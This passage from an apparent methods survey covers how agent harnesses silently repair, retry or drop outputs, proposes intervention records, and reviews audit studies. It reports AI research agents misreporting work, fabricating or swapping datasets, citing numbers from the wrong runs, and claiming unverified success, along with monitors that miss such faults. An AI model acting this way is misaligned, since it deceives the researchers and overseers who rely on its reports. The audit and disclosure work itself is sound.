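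None of the five fields covers how often the harness repaired, retried or replaced something. The accompanying template for a machine-readable report has a slot for passes per task, but none for repairs, defaults or retries within a pass. It counts failures by cause, but those counts omit failures that the harness fixed. A paper could therefore score 1 in every field even if a tenth of its answers were defaults.

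Zhang and colleagues, in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, propose a more detailed standard. They want every benchmark result to come with a "Harness Card" that covers seven layers:

- execution, including the sandbox and the limits on time and steps
- tools, including which errors trigger a retry and whether any tools are hidden from the model
- context, including how the harness shortens or retrieves history
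- scheduling, including the rules for stopping, retrying and rolling back
- observability, meaning what the harness logs
- verification, including the parser and any checks on output
- governance, meaning permissions and human approval

A reader would see retries in the scheduling layer and should see auto-repair in the verification layer, but the example card for the paper's own full harness omits some of this. The card lists self-checks, output validation and three attempts with increasing delays. A reader would learn only from the longer specification that the harness also retried malformed replies and normalised free-form output so that it would parse.

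Even the longer specification gives rules but not how often the harness applied them. Zhang and colleagues define a measure that would help but leave it for future work. Their Schema Compliance Rate is the share of model outputs that parse without harness intervention. It resembles $v$ in the earlier formulas, except that it counts outputs instead of tasks.

Cost can indicate hidden steps, but not reliably. GLM-5.1 cost $21.39 under the full harness and $13.86 under the improved one, which had no self-checks or rollbacks. For GPT-5.4, the difference was only 86 cents.

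### Gaps in reports of automated research

*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) starts from the ways a research claim can fail. For each one, it names the measure that currently hides the failure and the minimum evidence that would begin to expose it. We added the last column of this table.

| Failure | What hides it | Minimum evidence | Intervention the evidence could reveal |
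|---|---|---|---|
| Invented citation | Fluent prose | References that can be looked up | None |
| Overstated novelty | Ratings of the idea | Method used to check novelty | None |
| Weak baseline | Headline metric | Source of the baseline | Repairs that changed the baseline |
| Run that cannot be reproduced | A single score | Seeds and traces | Repairs, retries and defaults |
| Selected results | Best of several attempts | Number of attempts and selection rule | Selection and filtering |
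| Hidden human work | The label "autonomous" | Human involvement at each stage | Patches and choices made by people |
| Dangerous uses | Focus on the task | Safety review | None |

They also checked how many of 24 systems provide some of this evidence. Code is available for 83%, and 67% state the number of attempts and the selection rule. Only 38% release seeds or traces, and the share that release traces may be lower, because either one was enough to count. The 67% figure is uncertain because a second coder, who rechecked ten systems from their abstracts, agreed with the first on only six.

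Ding and colleagues say a usable trace includes a seed and the record of prompts, tool calls, models and outputs needed to reconstruct the run. A screenshot or a selected transcript is not enough. Even a trace that includes all of this can omit a repair like the fix for the missing bracket in the first section.

None of these three proposals asks specifically what the harness uses when the model's answer is missing.

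### A record for each intervention

We combined these proposals and the cases in earlier sections into the following record, and no published standard contains all of it. It describes the invented experiment in which a debugging model deleted a penalty that had crashed. The identifiers and hashes (checksums of the content) are also invented.

| Field | What to enter | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Run and step | Task, attempt and step | Penalty condition, attempt 2, step 14 |
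| Trigger | The error, time-out or score that set off the intervention | Crash: arrays of different lengths |
| Rule and version | The harness rule and the exact version of its code | "Debug after crash", version 3fa91c |
| Before | Original content and its hash | `loss = task_loss + lam * penalty(states)`; script hash 7b0e42 |
| After | New content and its hash | `loss = task_loss`; script hash c41d98 |
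| Actor | Fixed code, a named model version or a person | Debugging model, with its exact version |
| Effect on score | Result with and without the intervention, or "unknown" | Without: no result. With: 81.4% |
| Linked claim | The number or sentence that depends on it | "The penalty raises accuracy by 0.4 points" |

Anyone checking the claim can follow the link to the record of the deleted penalty. Without the link, they would have to find it among perhaps hundreds of records, most of them about brackets and file paths.

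The same fields work for other interventions. For a default, "before" holds the unusable reply and "after" holds the substituted value. If the harness discards a run, "after" is empty. For a selection, "before" lists all the candidates and "after" contains the one the harness kept.

The trigger field shows whether a retry followed a low score or a dropped connection. The harness should save the "before" content as soon as the reply arrives, before another tool can change it, as the linter changed the learning rate. The actor field should name the model that actually answered, because a provider may reroute a request. The evaluation software Inspect can record this.

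Software can fill in most of these fields when the intervention happens. The effect on the score is harder to record. If a grader can score the first reply alone, it can use the log to calculate what the score would have been without the intervention. For a run with many steps, the correct entry is often "unknown". The link to the claim can be added only when a person or model writes the paper, so the writer needs access to the records.

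### The summary in the paper

Few readers will open individual records, so the paper itself should include totals. The invented example below is for an agent that received 100 tasks. The number of correct answers in each row includes those from the rows above.

| What happened to the task | Tasks | Correct | Score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt used unchanged | 80 | 48 | 48.0% (strict score) |
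| Output repaired | 8 | 5 | 53.0% |
| Retried, with nine extra attempts in total | 6 | 3 | 56.0% |
| Default answer used | 3 | 1 | 57.0% |
| Excluded after a time-out | 3 | – | 58.8% (reported score) |

The last step adds no correct answers and raises the score only because the harness divides 57 by 97 instead of 100. If a paper reported only 58.8%, readers would not see the gap of almost 11 points between that score and the strict score.

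The first four rows all keep the denominator at 100, so readers can stop at whichever row suits their question. The order of the rows affects how much each one seems to add only if some tasks belong in more than one row. Tasks that the harness both retried and repaired should have their own row, so the total is still 100.

For runs with many steps, the summary should give both the share of steps and the share of runs that the harness altered, because changes to a tenth of the moves can affect nearly every match, as happened in the hide-and-seek game. A paper about a scientific finding should also report the number of ideas, experiments and drafts behind the published result, as Yamada and colleagues did for the AI Scientist, and list any repairs to the method, baseline, data or metric.

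### Systems that link claims to files

Some research systems already keep part of this record. The preprint *A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) describes 936 agents that produced 936 studies over twelve weeks. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from.

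The ledger, like AutoResearchClaw's registry, can expose an invented or miscopied number but cannot show that the output file is sound. Maier describes one submitted study whose script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. Every number in such a study could match its output file exactly, even though the score counted the model's failed attempts as correct. An intervention record would show each failed attempt and the answer that replaced it.

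*ARIS* (Yang, Li and Li, 2026) describes an open-source research harness that checks claims in three stages. First, a reviewing model inspects the evaluation code and results for faults such as model-generated reference answers or reported numbers that match no file. The system then labels each claim as supported, partly supported or invalidated and records it with the evidence in a claim ledger. Finally, a reviewer with no earlier conversation history compares the manuscript with the ledger, the raw results and the settings. This last check looks for results selected because they had the best random seed.

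ARIS retries failed experiments up to three times by default, with a different remedy for each class of error. Its event log includes times, tool names, parameter changes, and whether each step succeeded. Yang and colleagues do not list the content before and after a repair as logged, so a reader might learn from the log that a repair happened but not what it removed. They call the audit an advisory safety net because it does not stop a run, but a claim that fails the first stage cannot count as fully supported until someone resolves the problem.

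In Wang, Xie and colleagues' *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (2026), writing agents work from a registry that controls what they may claim. Each claim in the registry has links to files, a validation status and a label for how mature its evidence is. Completed runs, pilot results and audited claims have different labels, and a writing agent cannot move a pilot result to a higher label by describing it more confidently.

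One of the system's projects shows why such a check has to be compulsory. By the eighth iteration, the system had recommended nine times in its notes that a script be written to compare the paper with its source data, but it had not written one. The draft reported 12.3% for a figure that was 0.0% in the raw data. The system wrote the script in the eleventh iteration. In that iteration, 51 of 53 checks passed and the paper's headline ratio fell from 4.1 to 2.7.

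In another project, result files that should have held separate repeats of an experiment were identical byte for byte. A reader could spot this immediately by comparing the files' hashes. Wang and colleagues picked the cases by hand from their own system's files, so they show that such links can expose faults, but not how often they do.

A system can also refuse claims that aren't linked to a run. *Agon* (2026) describes EviBound, which accepts a claim only after checking that the run has a valid identifier, finished normally and produced the required files. Ding and colleagues report that, without such checks, an agent claimed success on all eight of its tasks although none had been verified. These checks would not catch a default, because a run that used one can still finish normally and produce every required file.

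### Is this much logging practical?

Long runs produce more text than anyone will read, so researchers should publish totals and intervention records along with the full trace. Some large projects already release their full traces. Wesley (2026), in *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment*, published all the agents' raw dialogues, proofs and verification code, and Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that the archive of the 936-agent study includes its chat logs and reviews. With only an archive, readers would still have to find the interventions themselves.

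Logging costs less than rerunning experiments. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi wrote patches of about 30 lines each that make two existing harnesses save a report after every run. Saving the text before and after a repair takes more work, but it needs no extra model calls, unlike rerunning tasks without the intervention. In Zhang and colleagues' grid, each combination of model and harness cost about $24 on average, so a benchmark team could often afford a rerun. A rerun would be much harder to afford in open-ended research. Kirgis and colleagues, for example, gave each agent $3,000 for model use.

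Companies may want to keep their prompts and repair rules secret. They can still publish how many outputs they repaired and how the score changed, which reveals little about the method. They can also publish hashes of the private content. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept a hash of the system prompt in place of the prompt. If the company later shows the prompt to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement, the auditor can check that it matches the hash. Until then, outsiders know only that the company has committed to some text, and must trust its description of that text. Yang and colleagues also warn that using AI tools to audit a whole code repository may send confidential code to an outside provider.

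Traces can also leak test answers, which later models might learn in training or find on the web. This is a good reason to delay publishing the traces, but not the counts of repairs and retries, which reveal no answers. A team can publish hashes of the traces immediately and release the traces themselves when it retires the tasks. For short answers, it should add secret random text before hashing. Otherwise, anyone could hash the letters A to D and see which one matches.

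The hardest problem is that the harness writes the log of its own actions. A bug that drops a finding may also drop the record of the loss, as happened with OpenAnt's count of skipped test files. One safeguard is to check the log against records kept elsewhere. In the invented summary, the agent made 109 attempts. If each attempt took one request, the provider's usage record should also show 109, and a higher number would mean that the log had missed some. The rows must also add up to the number of assigned tasks, which makes a lost task easier to notice.

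Storing the log separately from the agents and other systems that use it can also stop a later step from rewriting an earlier entry, but it cannot recover an event that the harness never recorded. *Symposium* (2026) proposes a framework that separates a research community's lasting record in this way.

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi found no false statements about disclosure in the twelve papers; every score of zero came from an omission. They conclude that harnesses should produce these disclosures automatically, because peer reviewers can't check information that nobody recorded. A team that wanted to deceive its readers could still falsify the log.

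## How can an auditor find interventions, and how well do audits work?

Publishing logs helps only if someone can use them to find faults. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested whether an auditor could do this for two open-source research systems prominent at the time, AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory. They looked for four faults in how the systems ran experiments, then measured how often a language-model auditor detected such faults with and without the logs and code.

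AI Scientist-v2 wrote its code with o3-mini, and the auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash. These models are now old, so the failure rates may not hold for current systems, but auditors can still reuse the tests.

### Four faults, tested one at a time

Luo and colleagues invented a research task so that the systems would not rely on published results they had seen in training. Each example is a sequence of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determines whether to accept or reject it. The rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol. Because the researchers controlled the rules and labels, they could change one condition at a time.

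In a test of benchmark choice, each system was asked to pick four datasets from a shuffled list of 20, which were made to increase in difficulty and given random names. When the list showed the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of AI Scientist-v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when it did not. Agent Laboratory chose without regard to difficulty, taking the first four datasets on the list in 82.4% of the runs where it made a choice.

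One audit tested AI Scientist-v2 and Agent Laboratory for data leakage, where information from the test set gets into training, by randomly flipping 20% or 30% of the test labels. A method that had not seen the test labels should then score no higher than about 80% or 70%. The audit found no clear evidence that either system had trained on test data. But AI Scientist-v2 reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in another, because it had cut down the supplied data or generated its own. Its papers did not always disclose this. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run, but it scored 66%, below the 70% ceiling, so the switch was visible only in the code and logs.

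The third fault was choosing a flattering metric. Luo and colleagues supplied two equally valid measures of accuracy and flipped labels so that one fell further. Agent Laboratory followed the order in which the prompt listed the measures. When shape-weighted accuracy came first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which the other measure was more flattering. AI Scientist-v2 used other measures instead of these two in 16 of 40 runs. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate manipulation in either system.

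The last test examined selection by the harness. Both systems use a language model to judge completed experiments, and the harness gives that model the test results. Luo and colleagues took sets of five experiments, left the training and validation scores unchanged, and reversed the order of the test scores. If the selection step ignored test results, its choices would not have changed.

| Experiment selected | Agent Laboratory, original | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist-v2, original | AI Scientist-v2, reversed |
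|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Each column covers 200 selections. Luo and colleagues call this post hoc selection bias, though the conference version of *The More You Automate, the Less You See* uses the name "positive result bias". The bias inflates the reported result, just as picking the best of several noisy scores does. The developers could prevent it by withholding test scores until the system has chosen.

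### How much do logs and code help?

Luo and colleagues then gave their auditor a set of projects, half with a given fault and half without. Some faults had occurred naturally. The team planted others, for example by editing the code so that the training data included the test data, and changing the logs to match. The auditor also received rules for detecting each fault.

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
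|---|---|---|
| Poor choice of benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misused metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

*The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026), the journal version of the study, adds a fifth fault, undisclosed changes to the dataset. Accuracy across all five faults was 53.7% from the audited paper alone, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing, and 81.5% with the logs and code.

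An auditor with 81.5% accuracy would still raise many false alarms in practice. That accuracy and the reported F1 score of 0.81, which combines the share of faults found with the share of flags that are correct, imply that the auditor found about 79% of faulty projects and wrongly flagged about 16% of sound ones. At those rates, if 10 of 100 projects had a particular fault, the auditor would raise about eight correct flags and 14 false ones, so someone would need to check each flag before concluding that a system was at fault.

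The auditor's task was also easier than an open-ended search, because it was told which fault to look for. Luo and colleagues describe it as a set of rule-guided prompts, not a general scientific auditor, and caution that it may miss misuse that leaves no sign in the logs or code. If the auditor has only the experiment's code and not the harness's, an unlogged repair by the harness could leave no such sign.

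### Reviewers who can open the files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, compared reviews done with and without access to the files behind papers written by newer agents. In their ResearchArena set-up, three agents wrote 117 papers on 13 computer-science topics. The agents were Claude Code (Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5). An automated reviewer scored each manuscript from 0 to 10. All three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and results, and two of the researchers inspected each paper alongside its files.

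| Agent | Score from the manuscript | Score with the files | Papers that contradict their files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% |

A paper counted as contradicting its files if its numbers differed from the recorded output, or if it described settings or components that the code did not use. Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared once reviewers could see the files.

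The falling scores are weaker evidence than the last column. The two kinds of review used different reviewers as well as different evidence, so some of the drop may have come from stricter reviewers. The inspection by hand avoids this problem because whether a reported number matches the results file doesn't depend on how strict the reviewer is. However, the two researchers judged each paper together, so there are no independent ratings to compare for agreement.

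Each agent also had to save a plan before running its experiments. This let the auditors notice missing work, since an experiment that never ran might otherwise leave no trace. Between 18% and 33% of each agent's papers departed from the plan, for instance by leaving out a baseline.

*FARS* (2026), which describes another automated research system, also combines expert review with an audit of each paper's source files. According to the paper, existing automated reviewers are not designed to detect invented results or methods that differ from the code.

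### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A number can match something in the files and still be wrong. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied papers from *Into the Unknown*, a benchmark in which nine agents each worked on 15 open research problems. A language-model judge had passed only 21 of the 135 submissions on integrity. Alfaqeeh and colleagues analysed all 540 judgments released with the benchmark and labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 submissions by hand.

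About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A simple check that a number appears anywhere in the files would have accepted 87–95% of these misattributed numbers. Any registry that stores measured values without tying each one to a particular run has the same weakness. If a harness has repaired and rerun an experiment several times, a number from an abandoned attempt could pass such a check.

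Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of each possible source. It tests the match against nearby decoy numbers and certifies the claim only if the right source stands out. The checker uses no language model, and the team fixed its rules before labelling any claims.

Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 labelled claims it certified to be traceable (92%, 95% interval 84% to 97%). On submissions held back for a final test, they judged 27 of 29 traceable. Two annotators independently labelled 48 claims and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect.

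The checker certified only about a quarter of the claims it evaluated. Annotators could trace 72% of the uncertified claims in the development sample and 57% in the held-out sample. A missing certificate is therefore a reason to check a claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. A language model given the same evidence recognised more traceable claims than the checker did, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

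An audit's pass rate also depends on the judge. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with another model in another harness, twice as many passed, though both judges ranked the groups of agents from different vendors in the same order. Readers who see a result such as "16% passed" therefore also need to know which judge was used and what harness it ran in.

### Auditing every step of a run

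Checking numbers against files cannot show how an agent obtained the numbers. *RIDAR* (Siow, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auditor that reads the whole trace and looks for 14 types of violation, from invented citations to claims that go beyond the evidence. One agent, running GLM-5.3 in Claude Code, reads the trace in segments and flags possible violations. A second agent, running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, verifies each one and searches for any that the first missed. Fixed code checks that the quoted evidence exists and makes sure that the first agent covers every segment.

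Seventeen AI researchers annotated 60 traces, which averaged almost 800 steps. Siow and colleagues compared the auditor's findings with these annotations. The auditor found 83.3% of the annotated violations, and 87.1% of its findings were correct, for an F1 score of 85.2%. The score fell to 72.5% when the auditor also had to name the right type of violation. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched the findings to the annotations, so these figures also depend on how accurately it matched them.

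Siow and colleagues then audited 300 runs by six combinations of model and harness. They reported 3,964 violations, with at least one in every run but one. Misreported work and inflated contributions made up 57.6% of the total. If the error rates from the annotated traces apply to these runs, about 500 of these findings are wrong and the auditor missed about 700 violations.

Siow and colleagues also deliberately gave agents opportunities to break the rules. They told agents not to use the held-out test files but left the files accessible, and they stated a 24-hour limit but let runs continue for 48. This made violations visible in the trace, whereas a harness that blocked access or stopped the run would have hidden what the agent would do.

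In another experiment, the auditor watched 60 runs as they happened and told the agent when it found a violation. The average number of violations left at the end fell from 14.9 to 9.4. This feedback is itself a harness intervention because it leads the agent to change its work, so a paper produced this way should disclose it. Part of the improvement may be specific to this auditor, because GLM-5.3 both gave the feedback and proposed violations in the final audit.

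Planting faults in otherwise sound material gives a cleaner measure of what an auditor misses, because the tester knows where the faults are. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) proposes a structured format that links claims to experiments, and reports such a test of its automated auditor. The auditor caught all 23 claims that cited a non-existent experiment and every planted fault in two other severe categories, but only 22% of "orphan" experiments, presumably ones that no claim refers to. That is a serious weakness for detecting selective reporting, since a system may have run an unmentioned experiment and left it out because of its result.

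### Testing the harness directly

All these audits examine what a system left behind. An auditor with access to the harness can also run it under controlled conditions and see what it does.

An auditor can find hidden interventions by replacing the model with a stand-in that returns prepared replies. These might include a correct reply, the same reply without its closing bracket, an empty reply, and a readable answer in an unexpected format. If the broken reply leads to a normal result and no deliverable mentions a repair, the harness has a hidden intervention. Evron's planted Python file worked on the same principle. The test doesn't require a judge, because the auditor knows what the harness received. It can show that a harness will hide a fault, but not how often that fault occurs with a real model.

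Replay measures what an intervention contributes. The auditor saves the model's replies from a real run and passes them through the harness again with one step, such as auto-repair, switched off. On a benchmark with one answer per task, this gives the exact change in score without new model calls.

A run with many steps is harder to replay. Once removing a repair changes what the model would have seen, its saved replies no longer apply. The auditor has to restart the model from that point and run it several times with the repair and several times without. If each version succeeds about half the time, then with 50 continuations of each, the difference in success rates has a standard error of ten percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a repair that determines whether the run succeeds, but not one that changes the success rate by three points.

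Repeating a run with nothing changed, as Jin and colleagues did, shows how much the results vary by chance. Replaying saved replies through an unchanged harness should give identical results. If the results differ, something else is varying, such as a random seed or a cache, and the auditor should find it before switching anything off.

### A version that runs without the model

An auditor can also remove the language model, keep everything else, and compare the results, as with the script that used no language model on ComtradeBench. *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation* (Ahmadi Achachlouei, 2026) turns this comparison into a full scoring protocol for banks, whose validators check the statistical models used in lending decisions.

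The protocol starts from a workflow of fixed tests with no language model. The bank then adds an agent for one task and changes nothing else. The agent gets credit for detecting a fault only if the fixed tests did not already report it. Missing and invalid outputs count as misses, as in intention-to-treat analysis.

Ahmadi Achachlouei tried the protocol on six versions of an invented credit scorecard, which together contain five faults. The fixed tests reported three of them, including a wrong weight that turns a rejected applicant into an accepted one. In one of the two they missed, the developer claims the predictions are acceptable although one group of customers had 45 defaults where the model predicted 20.

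No real agent took part. Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripts that imitate different ways of working and scored their output.

| What the script does | Faults found | Found beyond the fixed tests | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the ideal response | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Repeats the test report | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Escalates every case | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
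| Reports harmless differences as faults | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 9 of 14 harmless differences flagged |
| Accepts what the developer wrote | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 false statements endorsed |

A script that only repeats the fixed tests finds 60% of the faults, but none that those tests miss. Its total is the same as that of a script that endorses every false statement. When Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test for the excess defaults to the fixed workflow, the unchanged repeating script found four of the five faults, but still none beyond those the workflow had found.

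These results show that the protocol can distinguish behaviours whose correct scores are known in advance, but they are not evidence of how real agents behave or whether an agent would help a bank. Under the protocol, explaining a known fault well earns no detection credit and counts only as staff time saved, which Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet measured.

### Checks that passed by mistake

Ahmadi Achachlouei's account of earlier versions shows audit builders that passing every check does not rule out defects. Version 0.3 passed all 15 of its checks, version 0.4 all 41 and version 0.6 all 62, yet the three versions contained nine defects between them.

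| Version | Defects present despite a perfect result |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | The wording hinted at the answers. Any correctly formatted response counted as correct. The system under test shared code with the reference it was compared against. |
| 0.4 | Agents got credit for faults the fixed tests had reported. False alarms cost nothing. The tests missed boundary values and invalid inputs. The comparison never ran the system under test. The verifier silently repaired a tampered case file. |
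| 0.6 | Missing and invalid outputs dropped out of the denominator. |

Several of these are interventions that an audit is supposed to find. The verifier should have reported the tampered file. Instead, it repaired the file, which destroyed the evidence, and then passed the result. ResearchArena guarded against a similar problem by giving reviewing agents read-only access to the files.

The denominator defect has the same effect as filtering. If an agent finds one of the two faults that the fixed tests missed and returns an invalid reply for the other, its miss rate is calculated as 0% instead of 50%.

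To check that the defects stay fixed, Ahmadi Achachlouei reintroduced them in 16 altered versions of the software, a technique called mutation testing. The current suite of 64 checks rejects all 16, but three passed until Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote checks aimed at them, so the result is weak evidence that the suite would catch defects nobody has thought of. Three reworded hints at the answers still pass all 64 checks. Ahmadi Achachlouei led the AI-assisted reviews that found the nine defects, and no independent auditor has examined the software.

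### Which method fits the access available?

Auditors rarely have access to everything, and what they can get determines which interventions they can find.

| Method | Access needed | What it can detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the paper | Paper | Contradictions and implausible results | Most of what happened during the run |
| Tracing numbers to their source | Paper and result files | Invented or misattributed numbers | Faults in the experiment behind a correctly reported number |
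| Auditing the trace | Logs and code | Swapped data, dropped runs, claims that differ from the work | Steps that nobody logged |
| Planting faulty inputs | A working harness | Silent repairs, defaults and losses | Faults nobody planted, and how often real ones occur |
| Replaying with one step off | Harness and saved replies, plus the model for long runs | The effect of that step on the score | Small effects in long runs |
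| Repeating without changes | Harness and model | Variation due to chance | Interventions that occur in every repeat |
| Running without the model | Harness and tasks | What the surrounding software achieves alone | Which of the model's decisions helped |

An auditor can often plant inputs even when a company keeps its code secret. If users can choose which model service the harness contacts, the auditor can direct it to a stand-in service and examine only the deliverables.

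The same test can reveal whether a log is complete enough to rely on. An auditor can plant faults that should each produce an intervention record and count how many do. If all $n$ appear, the highest rate of missed records still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Ahmadi Achachlouei uses this formula for agent failures, but it works equally well for missing log entries. After 12 successes out of 12, the miss rate could still be as high as 22%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes 299 successes out of 299. The faults must be independent, because 299 replies that all lack a bracket would test little more than a single such reply.
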